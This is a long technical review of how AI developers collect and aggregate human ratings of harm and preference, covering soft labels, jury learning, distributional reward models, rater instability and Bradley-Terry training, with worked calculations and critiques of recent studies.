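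Most safety datasets don't report enough about their raters for even this kind of analysis. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where they came from. Age, gender and ethnicity had statistically significant effects in most of the eight, but accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters on average. The same was true of raters' cultural zone, a grouping of countries by their answers to an international survey of values.

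Saakyan and colleagues then divided countries into four broad cultural groups and looked for items that probably only one group would consider unsafe. Roughly 10% of items met this description, which they interpret as the share that a project would wrongly mark safe if it left out that group. In one case, a commenter angrily asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters from one group found the comment harmful, and none of the eight from another did.

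Some of that 10% is probably due to chance. The method allows groups of as few as three raters. If two groups of three had identical views, and each person had a 30% chance of calling any item unsafe, the method would classify about 17% of items as culturally sensitive. The main datasets had 26 or more raters per item, so chance should have had less influence on them. With a stricter threshold, Saakyan and colleagues' estimate falls to about 3%.

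### PluriHarms

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) study the cases that most safety datasets leave out. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from completely benign (0) to unambiguously harmful (1). They then selected 150 of the roughly 62,600 versions, aiming for 64% at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and only 1% at each end of the scale.

One hundred people in the United States then rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The scale ran from a question about the weather at the bottom to a request for help trafficking children at the top. Li and colleagues told people to rely on their own values for everything in between. People rated only the requests, so the study measures disagreement about what users ask, not about how a model replies.

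People disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One example was a question about which tools the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm, which could come from a nurse or from someone in danger. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because ratings can't spread far when their average is close to 0 or 100. The ends of the scale also contained only a few prompts.

Li and colleagues tested how well prompt content and rater traits predicted the ratings. The table's last column converts the reported share of variance explained into the approximate reduction in typical (root mean square) error compared with always guessing the overall average.

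| What the prediction uses | Variance explained | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% | about 15% |
| Traits of the rater | 2.3% | about 1% |
| Traits and their combinations | 6.9% | about 3.5% |

The prompt's request therefore affected ratings much more than who was rating it. Ratings were higher for prompts with signs of direct danger, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime, and lower for psychological and social harm. People who had experienced more toxicity online, or used social media more often, tended to give higher ratings. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation were not selected for the model as predictors on their own.

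Li and colleagues argue that the 2.3% is small by design, since most of the variation comes from differences between prompts. That is a reasonable defense of the claim that traits have some effect. But a developer who knew only a rater's demographics and psychological questionnaire answers would predict that person's ratings very poorly.

Individuals' past ratings were more informative. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points out of 100. When they gave it everyone's average ratings instead, the error was about 25 points, barely below the 26 points it had with no examples.

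This is the best evidence in the study for keeping individual votes, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model had learned anyone's values. If one person rates everything 20 points higher than another, 100 examples will reveal that habit, and allowing for it will improve the predictions even if the two would refuse the same requests. Each person also rated each prompt only once, so the ratings alone don't show whether that person would give the same answer a week later.

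When Li and colleagues used the yes-or-no verdicts of the safety classifier WildGuard, its average error was 40 points, slightly worse than the 39 points from random guessing. This is weak evidence of whether WildGuard can recognize danger, because the prompts were mostly borderline, and a verdict of 0 or 100 is bound to be far from most people's ratings of such prompts.

### Soft labels and separate predictions

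The simplest way to keep disagreement is a soft label, which records the share of raters who voted "harmful". Write q for that share and p for the probability of "harmful" that the model assigns. The loss is the same cross-entropy that developers use for single verdicts, with q in place of 0 or 1:

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Cross-entropy loss on a soft label is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the raters' split, so the model learns to predict that split. Suppose two of three raters vote "harmful" and the model assigns "harmful" a probability of 0.99. The loss is only 0.01 with a majority label but about 1.54 with a soft label, and the soft-label loss would fall to 0.64 if the model predicted two-thirds. Training on each vote as a separate example has the same effect, because the average loss over the votes equals the soft-label loss.

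Soft labels need larger panels than developers usually pay for. If 30% of a population would call a response harmful, three raters drawn at random from it will all call it safe 34% of the time, and the soft label will record no disagreement. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Jury Learning*. A soft label shows how many people disagreed but not who they were, so a label of 0.3 looks the same whether the dissenters were scattered at random or included everyone the response insulted.

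Davani and colleagues preserve disagreement among raters by training one model to predict each rater's labels separately. The shared part of the model turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and a small layer for each rater uses those numbers to predict that rater's label. The loss for one text is the sum of the cross-entropy losses for the raters who labeled it. All the labels help train the shared part, but each rater's layer learns only from that person's labels.

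One of their datasets has 18 raters and about three labels for each social media post. The trained model predicts how all 18 raters would label a new post, then takes a majority vote of those predictions. If the predicted vote is close, a developer can send the post to a person for review.

A separate layer for every rater becomes impractical when thousands of people each label a few items. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead proposes grouping raters who tend to agree and making one prediction per group. This avoids having to decide in advance which demographic traits matter, but members of a group may agree because they share a misunderstanding.

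### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues let the developer choose which predicted raters get a vote. They worked with 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. Their model combines the text of a comment with what it has learned about the rater and the rater's groups, rather as a film service predicts what a customer will like. Its loss is the average squared difference between actual and predicted ratings:

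loss = average of (actual rating − predicted rating)²

To classify a new comment, the system follows these steps:

1. The developer fills the seats of a jury by type, for example six women and six men, or four seats for Black women.
2. The system draws people from the dataset who fit those seats, predicts each person's rating and averages the predictions.
3. It repeats the draw many times with different people.
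4. The median of the averages becomes the verdict, and the spread shows how often a similar jury would have decided differently.

Seats can also depend on the subject. A website could reserve four of the twelve seats for women when a comment appears under an article on women's rights. The InstructGPT paper had suggested giving extra weight to the people a response affects, and this is one way to do it.

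Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries changed the outcome for 14% of comments. The result shows that the choice of jurors matters in practice, but not that the new verdicts were better, since there is no neutral jury to compare them with.

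These jurors are predictions, so a person who rated as few as 20 comments for pay may have votes attributed to them on thousands they have never seen, with no chance to object. Taking the median of many juries protects against a few badly predicted jurors, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when most jurors are badly predicted. This could easily happen with a group that supplied few ratings.

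Other attempts to simulate groups have had mixed results. Saakyan and colleagues had four fairly small models predict the verdicts of the cultural groups they studied. On the one dataset with ratings from all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that always answered "unsafe". Larger models may do better, but a developer would need real ratings from each group to find out.

### Reward models that output a distribution

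A reward model normally gives each response one score, even if half the raters loved it and half hated it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) instead has the model output a range of possible scores with their probabilities. The paper addresses hidden context, its term for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

A simple version gives each response an average score m and a spread s, and treats the scores as normally distributed and independent. If a rater preferred response a to response b, the loss is

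loss = −log Φ((mₐ − m_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If a's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 1, the model expects people to prefer a about 76% of the time. If both spreads are 3, it expects 59%.

A developer can then choose responses by something other than their average score. Suppose 80% of people would give one response a score of 2 and the rest would give it −4, while everyone would give another response 0.5. The first has the higher average, 0.8. A developer who cares about the people worst affected would choose the second.

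The spread is hard to learn. When 70% of raters prefer one response to another, the two responses' average scores could be close together with small spreads, or further apart with large ones. Comparisons with other responses help distinguish these cases, but even a well-estimated spread doesn't show whether different people hold opposite views or the same people are unsure. *Distributional Preference Learning* does not establish when the estimated distribution will be accurate.

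### Who chooses the weights

All of these methods postpone the decision about what counts as harmful. A deployed model has to either answer a request or refuse it. If the developer sets the model to refuse whenever a soft label exceeds one half, the result is the same as a majority vote, although the soft label stores more information.

A developer could choose a different cut-off by comparing how bad each mistake would be. If a harmful answer is four times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, refusing is better once the chance of harm is above 20%. But this calculation only works if a soft label of 0.2 means a 20% chance that the response is harmful. If disagreement reflects different values, the label means that 20% of people object, not that they have a 20% chance of being right. To use the same formula, the developer has to decide how much one person's objection counts against another person's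 wish for an answer.

Jury learning makes this choice explicit. If jurors voted on the conversation about the lynching tree as the White and Black raters in DICES did, a jury of nine White and three Black members would on average give 44% of its votes to "unsafe", and a jury with six of each would give 53%. How the developer allocates three seats can therefore determine whether the conversation passes or fails.

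Gordon and colleagues would say this is an argument for their method. Majority voting also has weights, but they depend on who happened to sign up for the work, and nobody has to justify them. This is a strong reply to anyone who regards majority voting as neutral, but it doesn't establish that the developer is the right person to assign the seats, or that the seats correspond to what divides people. Developers can reserve seats only for traits that the dataset records, and PluriHarms suggests that these traits explain little of how people judge harm.

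People can also disagree about which group a response affects. For the comment about the Catholic Church, a developer could reserve jury seats for practicing Catholics or for former members who feel the Church has wronged them, and the two juries might well reach opposite verdicts.

An explicit voting rule doesn't remove the problem either, because reasonable rules can give different results. Suppose a model can answer a question fully, answer with precautions, or refuse. Of 100 people, 45 prefer a full answer, then precautions, then refusal; 35 have the opposite order; and 20 prefer precautions, then refusal, then a full answer. A developer who counts only first choices will pick the full answer, even though the other 55 people prefer either alternative to it.

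One could instead give each group a veto, so that the model refuses whenever any group finds a response harmful. Saakyan and colleagues come close to this by calling an item misclassified if only one cultural group would consider it unsafe. A veto protects groups that are usually outvoted, but it becomes more restrictive with every group added. If ten groups each objected to 5% of responses, independently of one another, the model would have to refuse about 40%.

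A veto also protects every kind of objection. Saakyan and colleagues describe a comment that praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters in one cultural group found it harmful, but only one of five in another did. People who approve of that comment might well consider a supportive reply to a gay teenager harmful, and under a veto their group could block the reply for everyone. Most developers would refuse to allow this, but to do so they need a reason other than the votes to count some objections and not others.

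### Personal standards

Personalization seems to avoid the choice, because each user's model follows that user's own idea of harm. It suits cases where the main risk is upsetting the user, as with graphic descriptions or crude jokes. The improvement from 25 to 20 points in PluriHarms suggests that developers could at least approximate people's standards.

It works badly when the harm falls on someone else. A man who wants help stalking his former partner may sincerely rate the request as harmless, but the partner's judgment matters more. Many of the harms developers worry about, including weapons, fraud and abuse, have victims who never use the model and so have no settings to adjust.

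Personalization also needs information about each user, and few people would rate 100 borderline prompts before using a chatbot. A developer could guess from demographics instead, but the guesses would often be wrong. In DIVE, women tended to see more harm in images than men, yet in a random pair of one woman and one man, the man would give the higher score about 45% of the time (counting ties as half). A stricter filter for all women would therefore rely on a stereotype that predicts little. Li and colleagues warn that others could misuse their findings to profile people, and Saakyan and colleagues add that collecting more data about raters makes it easier to identify them.

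Developers who offer personal settings therefore still need limits that no user can change. To set those limits, they have to decide whose objections count when the user doesn't object.

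## Whether disagreement shows differing values or unstable answers

A developer who weighs one rater's objection against another rater's wish for an answer assumes that the first rater would object again if asked later. Developers rarely check this, because they usually ask each rater about a response only once.

Suppose 30% of a panel calls a response harmful. The soft label is 0.3 whether 30% of people would always call it harmful and the rest never would, or everyone is unsure and has a 30% chance of calling it harmful on any given day. In the first case, a developer who drops the minority's votes loses information about what those people think. In the second, the label shows only that the case is close. There is no minority to represent, so a jury seat reserved for the objectors would go to whoever happened to vote that way.

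Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether disagreement comes from differing values or unstable answers before deciding how to combine votes. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on the scores of a reward model that learned from people's ratings.) They think many ratings don't express a preference at all, and they draw on about sixty years of research into how people answer surveys.

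### Three problems from survey research

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answer in one interview poorly predicted their answer in the next.

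Converse also noticed that answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. Real changes of mind would add up over time, so answers further apart would match less. For example, if everyone has a 10% chance of switching sides between interviews, 90% give the same answer after one interval and 82% after two. If 40% of people have a fixed opinion and the rest toss a coin each time, 70% give the same answer however long the gap. Converse concluded that the public's answers on one issue were close to this second pattern. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could make people with real opinions look just as unstable. If Achen is right, it would be a mistake to discard the answers instead of improving the question.

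People may also construct a preference only when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence for this in 1995. In a classic experiment, people chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over one with a small chance of a large win, but then put a higher price on the second bet. Developers make a similar choice of method when they have raters either compare responses or score them one at a time. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about which patient should get a kidney. Some participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons. They had relevant considerations but had not settled how to weigh them.

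The third problem is that raters can read the same word differently, so even raters with firm views may be answering different questions. Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different groups. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which might mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. "Harmful" could similarly mean dangerous or offensive.

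### Similar prompts with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers by reanalyzing two datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 mostly borderline prompts. PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. The participants rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and did not see the score from 1 to 100 that it recorded. PRISM scores therefore measure how much people liked a response, which could depend on many things besides harm.

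Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar lists. They then looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the differences they saw.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
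| Minimum similarity (1 = identical) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These percentages don't show how often people change their answer to the same question. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but in 70 of those the responses differed. Someone who scores a good response 80 and a bad one 40 is following Kirk and colleagues' instructions.

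The PRISM percentage is also uncertain. An appendix gives 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 pairs, and doesn't explain the difference. The 19.9% is hard to reconcile with the average gap of 23.7 points that Ghafouri and colleagues report for their 683 pairs. Even if every consistent pair had fallen just short of counting as inconsistent, the 136 inconsistent pairs would need to differ by nearly 60 points on average. But the higher percentage may be even weaker evidence of instability. PRISM participants saw up to four responses to each opening prompt, which makes up to about 48,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt. If most of the 43,933 pairs were of this kind, the 54.9% mainly shows that people liked some responses better than others.

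Similar prompts in PluriHarms may differ in harm by design, because Li and colleagues could keep two of the graded versions of the same original prompt. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differed in a way that should affect the ratings. In one of these four pairs, the first prompt asks how a named school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. About half the raters scored the second more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought they should. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" differences were in the expected direction, and only 31 were clearly in the wrong direction.

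### The 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. They read each pair and judged what had probably gone wrong.

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Task confusion | Real but unsettled view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
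| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests to produce something | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called this a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

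The paper takes the close match between content and category as support for its categories. But part of that match comes from using the content to assign the category. For example, if a greeting is treated as something nobody could plausibly have a preference about, any large difference in its scores will count as a non-attitude.

The 44 cases also can't show how common instability is, because Ghafouri and colleagues included only repeats with scores at least 15 points apart and don't report how many repeats received similar scores. Finding 44 such cases would be alarming among 50 exact repeats, but not among 5,000. Only four of the cases involved moral or political questions, so they provide little evidence about judgments of harm.

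Some of these repeats may not come from separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. In one of the 44 cases, a user gives thanks for some advice and the model replies with a remark about investing money. That exchange is unlikely to have occurred word for word in two conversations. If both copies were on one screen, the scores of 100 and 50 could mean that the person moved one slider and ignored the other. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. Checking which turn each score came from would show whether the ratings were made on separate occasions.

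### Reworded requests

The evidence from PluriHarms is more relevant to harm. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words. On these pairs, 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two about reverse-engineering an app, and 24% for two about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, where one person scored the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

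The result depends on whether the paired prompts are equivalent. One of the app prompts asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps and makes no such promise. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared two prompts about self-injury, they treated a stated wish to avoid the risks as a reason to rate one less harmful. By that standard, the app prompts aren't equivalent. On the reactor prompts, the average score fell from 79.6 to 64.7. The wording may have swayed the raters, or they may have seen a difference in danger that the researchers didn't.

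There is also no baseline for how much ratings vary when the wording stays the same, because each person rated each wording only once. If 15% of people would differ by more than 30 points when rating the same prompt again, the new wording would explain almost none of the 16.7%. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using reworded prompts, and two of them (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores. This survey was too small to establish a rate and also had no baseline.

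### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. If instability makes raters more lenient, adding more such raters won't cancel the error, and developers' labels will be too permissive.

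However, "inconsistency" has a different meaning in this analysis. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For every theme with at least five prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random

No rater scored the same prompt twice. The prompts within a theme can range from mild to severe, so this formula can penalize a rater for telling them apart. A rater who gives every prompt about children a score of 100 will look perfectly consistent on that theme.

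The scale's upper limit can also make raters look more consistent than they are, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the rater's own overall variance, which is also small, corrects for this only partly. Suppose a lenient rater gives five prompts on a dangerous theme scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and gives five other prompts 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The inconsistency ratio for the dangerous theme is about 0.38. A stricter rater sees the same differences between prompts but adds 30 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100. The dangerous prompts now get 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and the others get 40 to 80. The ratio falls to about 0.17, so the strict rater appears more than twice as consistent.

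Ghafouri and colleagues report a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score. At least some of that correlation could arise in this way, without any rater having changed their mind. They don't test this explanation in their appendices. In one appendix, they replace the 15-point threshold with one scaled to each rater's usual differences, but only for the pairs of similar prompts.

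The headline numbers also look too high. According to an appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when the simulated panels included only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they included only the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half therefore reversed 11.3% of verdicts, and the reported 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. The abstract's claim that filtering raters shifts average scores by more than 13 points has a similar problem. The gap between the two halves is 13.2 points, so dropping one of them would move the overall average by only about 6.6.

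Some verdicts would change even if the developer removed half the raters at random. If 52 out of 100 people call a prompt harmful, a random half of them will have the opposite majority roughly a quarter of the time. A comparison with random halves matters for PluriHarms because most of its prompts are borderline, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report one.

### Replies to two objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not fully explain the raters' inconsistencies, because they persist among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. This would be good evidence, but neither the paper nor its appendices give the figures. The researchers also accept that inattention may explain some of the 44 repeats, such as when someone gave 47 and then 1 to a response that merely copied the prompt.

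Another objection is that better statistical models of rater error, in the tradition of Dawid-Skene, could account for the instability. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different kinds of unstable answer need different treatment. They say a developer should discard an answer from someone with no opinion, but may want to keep a constructed preference and improve the question. They add that ordinary noise models are badly suited to errors that tend toward leniency, but this relies on the doubtful link between inconsistency and leniency. Their first point is more convincing, but a developer can act on it only by telling the two kinds of answer apart, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that both can produce the same pattern of scores.

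They concede that if someone prefers one response in 75% of contexts, this can be a weak but real preference, and that training on it is defensible. They also leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model. It could easily produce a worse one if it removes the raters who distinguish most carefully between mild and severe cases.

### Comparing people with themselves

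Developers can distinguish unstable answers from differing views by asking the same people the same question again. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls this test-retest and describes it as the standard method, though slow and expensive. It is most informative when developers compare how often people change their own answers with how often they disagree with each other.

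Suppose person i has probability pᵢ of calling a response harmful on any occasion, and m is the average of these probabilities. If answers on different occasions are independent,

disagreement within a person = average of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

disagreement between people = 2m(1 − m)

The second minus the first is twice the variance of pᵢ, so it measures lasting differences between people. In the opening example, two people disagree 42% of the time in both cases. If 30% of people always say "harmful" and the rest never do, nobody disagrees with themselves, and the whole 42% reflects lasting differences. If everyone has the same 30% chance of saying "harmful" each time, people disagree with themselves 42% of the time, and none of the disagreement between people reflects lasting differences.

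Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated, although their questions were about kidney transplants. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analyzed the answers of 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Six choices came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

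Two people who have the same usual answer, but each depart from it 16% of the time, will disagree with each other 27% of the time. The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data also disagreed about 27% of the time. Instability of a realistic size could therefore account for all of their disagreement, and only repeat ratings could rule this out. The match doesn't show that the contractors shared the same views, however, and choosing between patients may be harder than choosing between two replies.

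Unstable answers can't explain all the disagreement, though. Black and White raters voted differently on the conversation about the lynching tree, and a person's ratings of some PluriHarms prompts helped GPT-4.1 predict that person's ratings of others. Neither would happen if raters answered at random. Some disagreement about harm is therefore lasting, but these datasets don't show how much.

More concrete judgments may be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a delay with the order reversed. Depending on the aspect of similarity, they repeated 16 to 19 of their 24 ratings exactly and were never more than one point off. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that what raters judge affects how stable their ratings are.

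A rater's answers can also change systematically. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues studied relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone. A developer would want to ignore the change if it came from tiredness, but train on the later answers if people had worked out what mattered to them. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert label the parts of three Sumerian myths in sessions months apart. The labels changed, but they followed much the same sequence, offset by one step. Simply counting matching labels would have made the expert look far more erratic.

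Tests of whether rewording a prompt changes raters' answers also need exact repeats. A developer could show some raters the same prompt twice and others a reworded version the second time. If more answers change in the reworded group, the extra changes are due to the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank ordinary raters. A rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time will usually score between 65% and 95% over 20 repeats. Pooling the repeats from all raters would give a much better estimate of how unstable the labels are overall.

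### Consistent raters who mean different things

Repeat ratings can't reveal whether raters are consistently applying different meanings of "harmful". Suppose two raters both think a tasteless joke about a recent plane crash is offensive but not dangerous. One takes "harmful" to mean dangerous and always labels the joke harmless, while the other takes it to mean offensive and always labels it harmful. Each rater is consistent, so the comparison above attributes their whole disagreement to lasting differences. A developer might conclude that they have different values and build a separate model for each, even though they agree about the joke.

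The simplest check is to ask narrower questions, such as whether the joke could lead to injury and whether it insults anyone. If the two raters agree on those and disagree only on "harmful", they are using the word differently, and a clearer question would probably remove the disagreement. If they also disagree on whether the joke is insulting, they differ on more than the meaning of "harmful".

For larger groups, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest analyzing differential item functioning, which means comparing people from different groups who give similar ratings overall and looking for items on which the groups still diverge. This analysis doesn't show whether a group diverges because it reads the question differently or because it cares more about what the item describes, so the researchers also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the task.

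Even then, the rater who flags the joke may understand that the developer is worried about danger and still believe that insulting the bereaved harms them. Defining "harmful" as "dangerous" would make the two labels agree by overruling that belief.

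## What pooled labels do to trained models

Developers have to turn split votes into training data, whatever the reason raters disagreed. One option is to train on every vote. Another is to keep only the majority's verdict, which treats a seven-to-three split as if all ten raters had agreed.

### What the loss does with a split vote

Let q be the share of raters who prefer response A to response B, and let d be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. If the developer keeps every vote, the average Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is

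loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q, which means that

d = ln(q / (1 − q))

For a seven-to-three vote, the gap is about 0.85, as in the earlier example. Training widens the gap if it is smaller than this and narrows it if it is larger.

If the developer keeps only the verdict "A is better", the loss is −log σ(d) and its slope is σ(d) − 1, which is always negative. Every training step on this pair therefore widens the gap d. In practice, the gap stops growing because training ends or the same parameters also have to fit other pairs.

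Keeping every vote preserves the proportions of a split but not the reason for it, and the next stage of training may lose the proportions too. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If d is the gap between the scores for responses A and B, and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving A instead of B by exp(d/β). Suppose those odds were even and 70% of raters preferred A, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. With β at 1, the chatbot also chooses A 70% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the chatbot almost never chooses B, even though the reward model recorded the minority's votes correctly.

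### How a third response can change the winner

With only two responses, A gets the higher score whether the developer keeps every vote or only the verdict. With three, keeping only the verdict can change which response scores highest.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that, given unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. This count, named after an 18th-century voting rule, is the share of raters who prefer a response to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the mathematician Zermelo found the underlying identity before Bradley and Terry did.

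Suppose response A gives blunt medical advice, response B gives the same advice with a warning, and response C is a clumsier version of B. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 prefer B to C and C to A.

| Response | Votes won against each rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B (with a warning) | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
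| C (clumsy warning) | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

If the developer keeps every vote, B scores about 0.3 points higher than A. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. If the developer first reduces each pair to a majority verdict, A beats the other two and gets the highest score.

Either result is defensible, since A is the majority's first choice but 40% of raters rank it last. But B's lead depends on C, which nobody prefers to B. If the developer had never generated C, A would have won under both methods. Raters can also exploit the Borda count. If the 60 who like A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win. *Distributional Preference Learning* warns about this incentive to misreport.

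### Reward models and contested pairs

These calculations describe a reward model that can fit the votes it trains on, but a deployed reward model has to score new responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gap between a reward model's scores is smaller for new pairs that people disagree about.

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are datasets of general chatbot replies, compared in pairs. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

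Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
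| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements have nothing to do with harm, so the study mainly tests general preferences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of them reflect individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. That is plausible, but a rater's taste in length could vary from day to day, and single votes can't show whether it does. Sorting the causes was also partly subjective. When three of the researchers labeled the causes of another 50 pairs from each dataset, the kappas for their agreement were only 0.59 and 0.58.

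They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, some on majority verdicts and others on every vote, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. In the next table, accuracy is how often the model gave a higher score to the reply that a rater preferred. The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that the model rates a contested pair as more contested than an agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5.

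| Reward model | Accuracy (MultiPref / HelpSteer2) | Detection (MultiPref / HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| One score, majority verdicts | 66.3% / 68.3% | 0.458 / 0.482 |
| One score, every vote | 64.8% / 67.8% | 0.438 / 0.489 |
| Average and spread, every vote | 66.4% / 68.4% | 0.615 / 0.582 |

Keeping every vote did not help a single-score model recognize contested pairs. It made the model less confident on both contested and agreed pairs. On MultiPref pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the predicted probability of that choice fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The model probably learned general tendencies, such as how much raters like long replies, but couldn't tell from the text when a particular long reply would divide them.

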